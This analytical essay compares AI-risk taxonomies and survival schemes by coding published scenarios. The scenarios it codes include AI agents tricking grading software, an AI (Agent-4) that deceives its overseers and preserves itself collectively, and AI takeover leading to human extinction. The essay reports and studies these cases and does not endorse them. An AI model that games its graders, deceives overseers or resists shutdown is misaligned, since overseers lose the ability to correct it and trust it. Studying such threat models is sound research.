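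The good future comes from *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios with two endings each, published by the Centre for Future Generations. In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of high-quality training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In its Bright Winter ending, a last enormous training run brings only modest gains, AI stocks crash and many startups fold. Cheap, useful AI then spreads slowly enough for most people to adapt. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have strong defenses, and nobody creates a new bioweapon with AI. AI progress in 2026 has not leveled off like this, but that doesn't affect the coding, because a coder classifies what the text describes.

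### The codes

When a text offers several outcomes, the codes describe the worst one, so the Production Web is treated as ending in human extinction. An arrow marks a code that changes during the story.

| Scheme | Variable | Production Web | AI 2027, race ending | Gradual disempowerment | A Bright Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Martin | Speed | Slow | Fast | Slow | No code |
| | Systems | Many | One | Many | No code |
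| | Misalignment | Outer | Inner → outer | Neither | No code |
| Decisive or accumulative | Path | No trigger | Decisive | No trigger | No code |
| TASRA | Type | Diffusion of responsibility | Worse than expected → willful indifference | Diffusion of responsibility | No code |
| MIT | Entity | Other | AI | Other | No code |
| | Intent | Unintentional | Intentional | Unintentional | No code |
| | Timing | Post-deployment | Other | Post-deployment | No code |
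| Chin | Intent | Unintentional | Intentional | Unintentional | No code |
| | Competency | Competent | Competent | Competent | No code |
| | Entity | Combination | AI | Combination | No code |
| | Polarity | Multi-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent | No code |
| | Linearity | Non-linear | Non-linear | Non-linear | No code |
| | Reach | Externalized | Externalized | Externalized | No code |
| | Order | Second | First | Second | No code |

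### Where another coder might disagree: speed, systems and misalignment

Clarke and Martin coded an earlier version of the Production Web as slow, multipolar and outer-misaligned, and the table keeps those codes. The systems in that version maximize output, but in Critch and Russell's version they imitate business leaders, so a coder could argue that training worked as intended. Outer misalignment still seems the best fit, because the companies learned goals that left out human survival. With the shutdown ending, the story might not count as a takeover, since people who can switch off the companies still make the most consequential decisions.

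A coder who expects a single jump in capabilities could call AI 2027 slow, because each model builds on the last. But OpenBrain's worried researchers warn that years of progress are happening in weeks, which is fast by almost any baseline. The number of systems is also debatable, since Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies. The table counts them as one system because the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence, even though the individual copies don't mind being shut down.

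The type of misalignment changes between models. Agent-4 is a case of inner misalignment, because OpenBrain wanted an honest and helpful assistant but training reinforced other drives, including gaining knowledge and power. Agent-5 pursues exactly the goal that Agent-4 designed it to have, but that goal is terrible for people, which is outer misalignment. A coder who looks only at Agent-4 would record "inner" and miss the outer misalignment in Agent-5.

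Neither level fits gradual disempowerment well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Another coder might choose "outer" because the systems follow incentives that are poor substitutes for human welfare, much as in part 1 of "What failure looks like". The scenario would then have the same codes as the Production Web.

### Where another coder might disagree: triggers and responsibility

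Neither the Production Web nor gradual disempowerment has a triggering event, so the earlier decision rule codes both as "no trigger". A coder with only Kasirzadeh's two levels would probably choose "accumulative", although her definition requires a trigger. Chin's paper similarly describes gradual loss of control as a build-up that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with gradual disempowerment, which has none. If the Production Web ended in war, the war could count as the trigger, and the code would depend on whether the companies could have won it without first using up what people need to live.

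AI 2027 is coded as decisive if the coder treats the killing of humanity as the final event. The coder could instead choose the committee's vote, as the last event before recovery became impossible. The vote was disastrous only because Agent-4 had already deceived the company, so "accumulative" would be defensible. But a few months of deception inside one company is very different from the worldwide erosion Kasirzadeh has in mind.

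Under TASRA, the Production Web and gradual disempowerment clearly belong to diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell wrote the Production Web to illustrate that type, and no single group creates the AI in gradual disempowerment. AI 2027 is harder to code. OpenBrain expects Agent-4 to have a major impact and at first seems to trust it, which fits "worse than expected". After the safety team's warning and the vote, the company builds on Agent-4's work anyway, which is closer to willful indifference.

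But that second code assumes the people in charge believed the warning. In the story, the company's leaders apply some quick fixes and too easily convince themselves that they have dealt with the danger. A coder who accepts they were sincere would keep "worse than expected" throughout. The vote doesn't settle this, because some of the six may have expected a substantial risk and considered losing to China worse.

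A coder who read the tree literally could reach a stranger result by treating Agent-4 as the creator, since it created Agent-5. Agent-4 is unified, expects a major impact, wants to eliminate threats and is not a state, so the tree would lead to criminal weaponization. The table treats OpenBrain as the creator because Critch and Russell's examples of a unified group are all human.

### Where another coder might disagree: MIT's codes and Chin's

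MIT's entity variable requires the coder to identify the main cause. In Critch and Russell's summary of the Production Web, people hand over control under competitive pressure, fail to agree on when to slow down, and then suffer harm from automated companies. Gradual disempowerment also depends on both human choices and AI behavior. "Other" therefore suits both scenarios, especially since Slattery and colleagues extended its definition to cover interaction between humans and AI.

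By that reasoning, AI 2027 might also be "Other" because of the committee's vote. The table codes it as "AI" because Agent-4 deceives the people who are supposed to control it, while people in the other two stories give up control without being tricked. This is a difference of degree, and a coder could reasonably mark all three as "Other", or mark the Production Web as "AI" because automated companies do the damage.

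The intent code for the Production Web depends on whether the companies expected people to run out of water and oxygen, which Critch and Russell don't say. A strict coder would choose "Other", while a coder who assumes that such capable systems must have foreseen this would choose "intentional".

MIT counts only use by end users as deployment, so the timing of AI 2027 is hard to code. Agent-4 defeats its overseers while working inside OpenBrain, which is pre-deployment, but the extinction requires AI that acts in the wider world, so the table uses "Other". However, AI 2027 calls Agent-4's internal use "deployment", and MIT's coders were supposed to code each risk as the source presented it, which would make the whole story post-deployment.

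Gradual disempowerment seems plainly post-deployment, with one exception. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over a task. Some of the damage would then come before the expected AI arrived, so a strict coder would use "Other" here too.

Chin contrasts deliberate misuse with accidents, and nobody in AI 2027 misuses an AI, so a coder who follows that contrast literally would call the extinction unintentional. The table codes it as "intentional" because Agent-4 knowingly pursues its own interests. As with MIT's entity variable, a coder could cite the vote to choose "combination" instead of "AI".

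Linearity is also uncertain for AI 2027. Chin codes sudden loss of control as linear, but the story depends on AI systems that help build better AI systems, which is a feedback loop. A coder interested only in the final killing could still call the scenario linear.

The remaining disagreements concern reach and order. Chin codes gradual loss of control as internalized, but people who never adopt AI also lose their influence, so "externalized" is the better code under the written definition. Under the order code, job losses and growing dependence are first-order effects, and the later harms are second-order. For the Production Web, another coder might see the loss of farmland and water as a direct effect of production and choose "first".

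### Counting the failures

The table shows three kinds of failure. Two different scenarios can have identical codes, one scenario can need two codes because it changes midway, and a scenario can be impossible to code.

| Scheme | Pairs with identical codes | Scenarios that need two codes | Scenarios that cannot be coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Martin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisive or accumulative | 1 | 0 | 1 |
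| TASRA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIT | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chin | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a scheme codes two of the scenarios identically, they are always the Production Web and gradual disempowerment. The two have a lot in common, and someone sorting hundreds of scenarios might be content to group them. But the Production Web needs companies with bad goals, while gradual disempowerment could happen even if each AI served its owner faithfully. Remedies for one may do little for the other. A regulator could prevent the Production Web by breaking up the automated companies' closed loop of trade, but this wouldn't give a state funded by AI profits any reason to listen to its citizens.

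Using more variables doesn't necessarily distinguish more scenarios. Chin's competency, linearity and reach have the same level in all three catastrophes. Intent, entity, polarity and order vary, but each only separates AI 2027 from the other two. Chin's seven dimensions therefore make only one distinction among these scenarios, which TASRA makes with a single variable. A larger set of scenarios would probably show more differences. Clarke and Martin's scheme separates all three catastrophes because it includes the type of misalignment, although it has no proper level for gradual disempowerment.

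Several of these counts depend on the debatable codes. MIT's identical pair would get different codes if the coder attributed the Production Web to AI, and so would Chin's if gradual disempowerment were coded as internalized. Clarke and Martin's scheme would gain an identical pair if gradual disempowerment counted as outer misalignment. Between two and five of the schemes could therefore have an identical pair, depending on the coder. The pairs under TASRA and the decisive–accumulative distinction are the most secure. Still, a coder who insisted on a trigger would find that the two scenarios in the decisive–accumulative pair fit neither of Kasirzadeh's levels, so they would become two more scenarios that can't be coded.

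Different endings of the same scenario can also share codes. Under TASRA, MIT's scheme and Chin's, the Production Web has the same codes whether people shut the companies down or die out. Gradual disempowerment has the same codes under all five schemes whether people end up rich and powerless or unable to afford food, though most readers would consider that outcome one of the most important facts about the scenario.

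AI 2027 accounts for both cases in which a scenario needs two codes. The zeros for MIT's scheme and Chin's are misleading, because these schemes have levels that can cover a change during the story. In MIT's rows, "Other" covers a shift from human decisions to AI behavior in the Production Web and gradual disempowerment, and a shift from internal use to wider use in AI 2027. Chin's "combination" does the same for entity. TASRA and Clarke and Martin's scheme look worse in this comparison partly because they have no such level, so the coder has to notice the change.

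A Bright Winter doesn't fit any of the schemes. It has no takeover, no existential catastrophe and no harm on the scale that TASRA requires, and it isn't the kind of risk that MIT or Chin classifies. A coder could record its AI progress as slow but would have to leave most of the other variables blank.

If A Bright Winter were coded by the harm it does contain, it would get the same codes under MIT's scheme as Decentralised Mayhem, a worse ending to the Plateau that Özcan and colleagues wrote as its opposite. Cybercrime rises in A Bright Winter, and that harm is human, intentional and post-deployment. In Decentralised Mayhem, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely downloadable model, and uncensored versions spread online. Hackers use them in a wave of ransomware attacks on shops, delivery networks and local governments, and this ending's main harm has the same three codes.

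Coders will often face this temptation, because nearly every good future of reasonable length will contain something they could classify as a risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that scenarios without disruption are unlikely, and even its mild ending includes a stock market crash. A code based on such an event would describe a sentence or two of the text, but not how the world turned out.

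### What happens to TASRA in MIT's database

The schemes also conflict in published data. When Slattery and colleagues coded TASRA for the AI Risk Repository, they used "Human" and "AI" for entity but never "Other". They used both "Intentional" and "Unintentional" for intent, and "Post-deployment" and "Other" for timing.

The missing "Other" code for entity is surprising because TASRA's first type, diffusion of responsibility, has no single institution that is primarily responsible. Either the coder gave this type a definite entity, or the type has no causal codes at all, like 14% of the risks in the database. The published summary covers whole documents, so it doesn't show which is true. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the database links each risk to its source and codes, so anyone who relies on the translation should look up this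 type's entry there first.

A definite code wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since MIT defines "human" as a cause that lies in a decision or action by humans, and a thousand managers in competing companies are all human. But it would lose information, because MIT's variable records what kind of agent caused the harm, while TASRA's first question is whether one group was accountable for creating the AI. If both cases are coded "human", a reader of the database can't distinguish a single reckless company from a thousand companies that each contributed a little.

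Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies partly because broad causes like this one don't map onto narrower categories such as misuse. They give diffusion of responsibility as an example. But the Causal Taxonomy, which they designed for broad causes, has no variable for the number of responsible parties.

The other five types also become harder to tell apart. Criminal and state weaponization are both coded as human and intentional. Willful indifference can get the same codes, because MIT's broad definition of "intentional" seems to include harm that a company foresees and accepts. "Bigger than expected" and "worse than expected" are both unintentional, and the entity code depends on the story. In the hate speech leak, a coder might choose "human" because people failed to protect the data. In the email assistant story, "AI" is more natural because the AI learns the harmful behavior by itself.

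Someone who knows the TASRA type can therefore often guess MIT's entity and intent, but the reverse is much harder because a risk coded as human and intentional could involve a criminal gang, an army or a company that ignores its own staff. MIT also codes timing, which TASRA does not, but this adds little here because none of TASRA's coded risks is pre-deployment.

The Production Web is "Other" on entity in the comparison table, but no TASRA risk has that code in MIT's data. The unit of coding may explain the difference. Slattery and colleagues probably coded the short description of diffusion of responsibility rather than the story, in which people and machines act in turn.

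The journal version's wording of "Other" also suits the Production Web better than the earlier wording. The share of risks coded "Other" for entity barely changed, so there is no sign that the team recoded many older entries to match. Anyone who adds new scenarios to the old data should keep the original TASRA type beside the MIT codes, because nobody can reconstruct the type from those codes.

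## Whether risk taxonomies can show gaps across whole futures

A researcher who has coded a collection of scenarios can lay the results out as a grid and look for empty cells. A cell may be empty because writers have overlooked that future, but there can be other reasons.

In the simplest case, a cell is empty because nobody has written the story yet, as with the fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned takeover missing from Clarke and Martin's grid. Only this kind of empty cell is a gap, meaning a possible combination of levels that no scenario in the collection describes.

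Other cells are empty because no story could fill them. Suppose a scheme records whether anyone ever builds human-level AI and, separately, which country builds it first. One of its cells will combine "nobody builds it" with "France builds it first".

A cell can also be empty because of how the scheme measures its axes. In Apollo's graph, the corner for severe but brief disasters will stay empty whatever scenarios people write, because both axes use the same cost estimate. Some futures have no cell at all. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who made that graph, excluded human disempowerment, and A Bright Winter, a mild future, received no code under any of the five schemes compared earlier.

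A researcher can tell these cases apart most quickly by writing a paragraph-long story for the cell and then coding it. If the story contradicts itself, the combination is impossible. If the story makes sense but the rules place it in a different cell or in "Other", the scheme can't record the combination. If it lands in the intended cell, the researcher has found a gap and started to fill it.

### What the schemes record

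The table below lists twelve things a reader might want to know about a whole future. "Partly" means the scheme records something close to the item, or mixes the item with something else. "Harm only" means the scheme has a category for the bad version but not for the good one. The MIT column covers both the Causal and the Domain Taxonomy.

| Dimension | Clarke and Martin | Decisive or accumulative | TASRA | MIT | Chin | Apollo |
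|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intent | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speed | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Polarity | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Severity | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reversibility | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Calendar time | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Government response | No | No | No | Harm only | No | No |
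| Geography | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Distribution of benefits | No | No | No | Harm only | No | No |
| Treatment of AI systems | No | No | No | Harm only | No | No |
| Outcomes without harm | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Only four of the twelve rows contain a plain "Yes". MIT's timing variable records whether a harm occurs before or after the product's release, so it doesn't count as calendar time, and disasters in 2027 and 2090 can get the same code. None of the schemes would distinguish a collapse that spares Africa from one that doesn't.

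The "harm only" entries come from MIT's subdomains for governance failure, for concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits, and for AI welfare and rights. A coder can use them to record a government that fails to regulate AI, but not one that regulates it well. These entries are incomplete as dimensions, because a dimension needs at least two levels and each entry has only the harmful one.

### Why harms alone are not enough

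The bottom row of the table matters most. Suppose a researcher codes 50 disasters and finds that AI companies are racing one another in 40 of them. The researcher can't conclude from this that racing leads to disaster without knowing how often companies also race in good futures. If they race in 40 out of 50 good futures, racing doesn't separate the two groups at all, and if they race in only 10, it separates them quite well. The researcher can't learn which is true by studying only disasters, however finely the scheme divides them. Adding good futures would still only show what writers believe makes the difference, but that is more than any of the six schemes can show.

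An exhaustive taxonomy has the same problem. Critch and Russell's tree covers every societal harm, but only harms. A coder could assign many scenarios to each of its six types without learning what a society that avoided all six had done differently.

People who manage risks can reply that the gaps they need to find are among harms. A hospital's safety officer wants a list of ways the ventilators could fail, and a description of a ward where everyone recovers would add nothing to it. Nobody would be prepared for a disaster missing from the list, whereas leaving out a utopia does no damage. This reply seems right for anyone deciding which dangers to prepare for.

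The reply is weaker when a precaution would also prevent benefits. A ban on powerful AI might prevent both an AI-designed pathogen and an AI-designed vaccine that would have ended some other epidemic, but a taxonomy of harms includes only the pathogen. Someone who uses such a taxonomy to compare policies will tend to favor the most restrictive one.

A risk taxonomy fails altogether when a harm is part of the reason a future turns out well. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, imagines an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody feels any need to halt AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further research in time. A risk taxonomy would classify the city's destruction only as a harm. The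 three philosophers argue that people should be ready to use an accident to win support for a ban. They aren't recommending that anyone let cities be destroyed, and in a later reply they stress that they don't support causing accidents. Nobody can see the value of being ready by looking at accidents alone.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and his co-authors reverse the usual taxonomy by classifying the ways humanity might survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways.

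- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI emerges, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The four stories can overlap, since humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. Cappelen and colleagues therefore take the stories in order and ask how likely each is to succeed if the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then the product of the four chances of failure. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In one example, a person gives each story between a 5% and 25% chance of success, and Cappelen and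 colleagues put the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

A coder could check the stories in the same order and record the first one that succeeds. The scheme would then have four codes for survival and one for destruction, whereas the risk schemes have many codes for disasters and none for anything else. Hawthorne and his co-authors deliberately set aside how AI would destroy humanity, so destruction by a sudden engineered virus and destruction by slow economic disempowerment would get the same code.

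The two premises cover every case, because AI either becomes extremely powerful or doesn't, and if it does, it either destroys humanity or doesn't. The four stories leave some cases out. For example, if a war destroyed the world's chip factories and nobody rebuilt them, AI might never become extremely powerful, even though no scientific barrier or ban had stopped it.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung presses this objection with futures in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the well-behaved ones restrain the others. These futures involve no plateau, and they don't fit oversight well because AI systems, rather than people, do the restraining. In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story. If it had a 50% chance of success after the other four had failed, the estimate of 6.25% would fall to about 3.1%. Omitting a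 category from a taxonomy of survival therefore makes the future look more dangerous than it is, the opposite of the effect of omitting one from a taxonomy of disasters.

They doubt that other missing stories would change the estimate much. They compare their list to the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. Some other reason is possible but would be surprising. The analogy is weaker than it looks because people know from experience why friends miss parties, and they have no such experience of a civilization living alongside superhuman AI. They also say that their way of dividing up the future isn't uniquely correct.

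Some futures are hard to fit into the four stories. Cappelen and colleagues call rescue by God or by aliens a very special case of oversight, and they suggest treating humans who upload their minds and merge with AI as a special case of alignment. This keeps the list short by obscuring which futures fit badly.

"Survival" is also very broad. It excludes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. But it includes futures in which AI systems govern humanity and leave people fairly free in their private lives. Such a future would get the same code as a democracy with helpful AI if the AI's goals explained why humanity survived in both.

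The time frame is a few thousand years, but most published scenarios stop after a few decades. A Bright Winter looks like a technical plateau, but a coder can't tell from the text whether the plateau lasts until the year 4000.

### Vredenburgh's objection

Vredenburgh thinks the model leaves out two things, one of which is well-being. If AI systems compete with people for resources, humanity might survive with its autonomy intact but live so poorly that the outcome is about as bad as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition omits this outcome, but they doubt it is likely, and ask why competition that drove people down to subsistence would stop there. One answer is that an AI could take most of the world's land and energy and leave the rest because it wasn't worth the trouble, much as people have left some animals a few poor patches of habitat.

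Vredenburgh's other, deeper objection concerns accumulative risk. In the model, a technical plateau is enough to save humanity. But fairly weak AI, spread through banks, governments and armies, could make all of them more fragile until some shock brings them down together. Vredenburgh compares this to the years before the financial crisis, when banks held less and less cash in reserve. They could still borrow from one another when they ran short, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system was close to its tipping point. A plateau in AI capabilities wouldn't stop institutions from growing more fragile, and small accidents might not give the warning that a cultural plateau needs.

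Cappelen and colleagues answer that their long time frame already covers such cases. If weak AI systems caused extinction over several centuries, they say, this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because the systems would have proved powerful enough to cause extinction.

This rescues the definition but makes it harder to apply. "Extremely powerful" now means something close to "able to destroy humanity by any route, given enough time", so looking at what AI can do doesn't show whether it has reached a plateau. Two futures could have identical AI systems but differ in how careful their institutions are, and a coder might have to call the systems weak in the careful future and extremely powerful in the careless one. Those futures differ in how people used AI, and the four stories have no variable for that. Vredenburgh suggests regular stress tests for social systems, like the ones central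 banks run on lenders, which is a way to survive that isn't on the list.

### Three doctrines

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts' expectations into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligent AI keeps control of it and gains the power to overwhelm everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligent AI and either dies out or is permanently powerless. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do now, but countries and economies continue in recognizable form.

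This scheme adds the replacement doctrine, which allows for futures that aren't catastrophes. It covers expectations of cured diseases and doubled lifespans as well as mass unemployment. But all of these get the same label, so someone who wanted to know whether most people end up better off would have to go back to the texts.

The unit being coded also differs, because a scenario describes one course of events, while an expert can spread belief over several. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one category. For instance, they cite Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the replacement doctrine and also in their account of the dominance doctrine. A coder who had to choose one doctrine would lose what the essay contributes to the other.

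The doctrines differ mainly on whether AI overturns the existing order and whether people stay in control of it. Dominance is the doctrine in which AI overturns the order and people stay in control, but it also requires a single winner. A future in which many countries jointly control superintelligent AI and share what it produces therefore fits none of the three doctrines. The three may fairly describe what the experts in the survey believe, but they leave out one of the futures people would most like to reach.

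### Fifteen million combinations and four futures

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) combines risk variables with broader ones using general morphological analysis. In this method, researchers list the important variables and their levels, rule out self-contradictory combinations, and build scenarios from the rest. The paper's 14 variables include the capability of AI, how quickly it advances, when advanced AI arrives, which region builds it, how companies and countries compete, and how strong international governance is.

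Four variables have four levels and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues say there are 47 levels in total, but their definitions list 46, which is also the total implied by their multiplication. Some levels overlap. "Less than 20 years" means before 2040 and "20 to 40 years" means between 2035 and 2070, so a story in which advanced AI arrives in 2038 fits both.

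These 15 million combinations still leave out good outcomes. The variable for the dominant risk has the levels misuse, failures and structural risk, with no level for "none". All three levels of the variable for technical safety are unsolved problems. A coder can record strong governance and international cooperation, but only in a future that also has a dominant risk and a serious technical flaw.

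To choose among them, the researchers surveyed people with some knowledge of AI risk, who rated each level separately. The survey produced 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. The researchers averaged the ratings for pairs of levels, used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups, and wrote four futures from those groups. In the mildest, Balancing Act, countries turn inward, AI advances slowly, and cyberattacks are the main danger. In the most severe, Emergence, an arms race leads to a sudden jump to superintelligence. The researchers say the four "span the universe of plausible futures".

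The ratings can't show how likely a combination of conditions is. Respondents gave human-level AI a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive, moderately fast transition 0.55, and the pair received the average, 0.53. If these are probabilities, the chance of both can't be higher than 0.51, and if the two are independent, it is about 0.28. Averaging therefore makes every combination look about as likely as its parts. The algorithm also groups levels that received similar scores, even though they may not belong in the same scenario. Kilian and colleagues remark that some conditions in the Accelerating Change scenario, such as good safety standards in a tense world, are less intuitive. They welcome this as a source of unusual combinations. It may be one, but a reader can't tell whether such a combination is a real insight or a product of the scoring method.

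### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, uses a much smaller grid. It examines whether one actor or several develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, and how this affects the balance of power.

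| Outcome | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues wrote a scenario for every cell in this grid, but they say the set still isn't comprehensive. They looked for extreme outcomes rather than probable ones, and they assumed from the start that AGI is possible and transformative, which rules out a future like A Bright Winter. They also warn that any blind spots in the views of the 26 experts they interviewed may have carried over into their work.

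The grid adds a range of outcomes, not all of them disasters, and a place for a halt. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes The Corked Bottle as a world that stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction, so one scenario contains both a harm and the response to it. But the grid has no row in which the United States and its adversaries both gain. The rows can also overlap, since a halt might leave one side stronger. They describe outcomes for countries, so a future in which the United States becomes dominant while most Americans lose their livelihoods would go in the top row.

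The table returns to the six dimensions for which none of the risk schemes had a "Yes" or a "Partly".

| Dimension | Cappelen and colleagues | Amadori and colleagues | Kilian and colleagues | Pavel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | No | No | Yes | No |
| Government response | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Geography | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Distribution of benefits | No | No | Partly | Partly |
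| Treatment of AI systems | No | No | No | No |
| Outcomes without harm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A study of whole futures most needs a record of how governments respond and room for outcomes without harm, and no scheme has a "Yes" for both. None of the schemes records how people treat AI systems either. Cappelen and colleagues come closest, because they argue that extending rights to AI systems and treating them as partners might make peaceful coexistence more likely. But this is advice about how to reach the alignment story, and their scheme gives the same code to a future in which AI systems flourish and one in which they obey and suffer.

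A researcher can borrow the missing dimensions from fields that have long written scenarios about whole societies. Özcan and colleagues also used morphological analysis and expert consultation to develop their AI futures. The Centre for Future Generations lists Shell's energy scenarios and the climate researchers' Shared Socioeconomic Pathways among the models for these scenarios. It says the climate pathways were a reminder to consider governance capacity, inequality and sustainability.

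### How much of a grid can fifty scenarios cover?

In a scheme with seven three-level variables, fifty scenarios can fill at most 50 of the 2,187 cells. At least 97.7% of the cells would be empty even if the writers had worked together to make their scenarios as different as possible. An empty cell is therefore almost no evidence that writers have neglected that combination of values.

Covering every pair of levels is a much smaller task. Seven variables form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs of variables, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, for 189 in total. Each scenario has one level on each variable, so it covers 21 of the 189 combinations. Nine scenarios would be enough if no combination were repeated (189 / 21 = 9). With seven variables some repetition is unavoidable, but about a dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover all 189.

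A missing pair is also much better evidence than an empty cell. If 50 scenarios had levels chosen at random, each would have an 8/9 chance of missing a given pair, and the chance that all 50 missed it would be (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.3%. On average, about 0.5 of the 189 pairs would be missing. So if a real collection of 50 lacks 20 pairs, chance is unlikely to be the reason. Either the writers avoid those combinations, perhaps because they copy one another, or the combinations don't make sense.

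Checking pairs of levels can miss gaps in combinations of three. A collection might include one story with fast AI progress and a strong government response, another with fast progress and widely shared benefits, and a third with a strong response and shared benefits, yet never describe a future with all three. Covering every combination of three levels takes at least 27 scenarios, because there are 35 × 27 = 945 combinations and each scenario covers 35. A collection of 50 could do this, but only if someone chose the scenarios for that purpose.

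Pairs of levels are easy to miscount, as Kilian and colleagues' scheme shows. Their 46 levels form only 981 pairs in which the two levels belong to different variables. They report using 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, so some pairs must appear more than once.

### Removing the impossible first

In the scheme with seven variables, each impossible pair of levels rules out 3⁵ = 243 cells, a ninth of the grid. Two such pairs with no variable in common rule out 459, which leaves 1,728. The share that 50 scenarios could fill then rises only slightly, from 2.3% to 2.9%. Removing impossible combinations matters more because they would otherwise fill up the list of supposedly neglected futures, since nobody writes scenarios that contain them. They also make it harder to cover the pairs efficiently. If one of the dozen planned scenarios contains an impossible pair, nobody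 can write it, and the 20 other pairs it was meant to cover may go missing too.

The safest pairs of values to rule out first are those whose definitions conflict. In Kilian and colleagues' scheme, "low" capability means AI stays roughly as capable as it is now, and a "fast" transition means it goes from human level to superintelligence within days, so no future can have both. Ruling out this pair removes a sixteenth of the grid, or 944,784 combinations.

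The same check can expose a badly written level. Kilian and colleagues specify in their definition of "misuse" that alignment is under control, but all three levels of their technical safety variable describe alignment problems that remain dangerous. On a strict reading, every combination that includes misuse contradicts itself, and the researcher would have to remove a third of the grid. But people could misuse well-aligned AI, so the researcher should instead add a "solved" level to the safety variable and keep the combinations.

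Deleting too many combinations is the greater danger, because strange futures are easy to mistake for impossible ones. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A researcher can guard against this by writing down why the two definitions in each deleted pair contradict each other. The contradiction is easy to state for a future in which nobody builds human-level AI and France builds it first. For a future in which one country halts its AI research for ten years while its rivals continue, the researcher might write that no government would do it. That is a forecast about governments, not a contradiction between the definitions, so the combination should stay in the grid.
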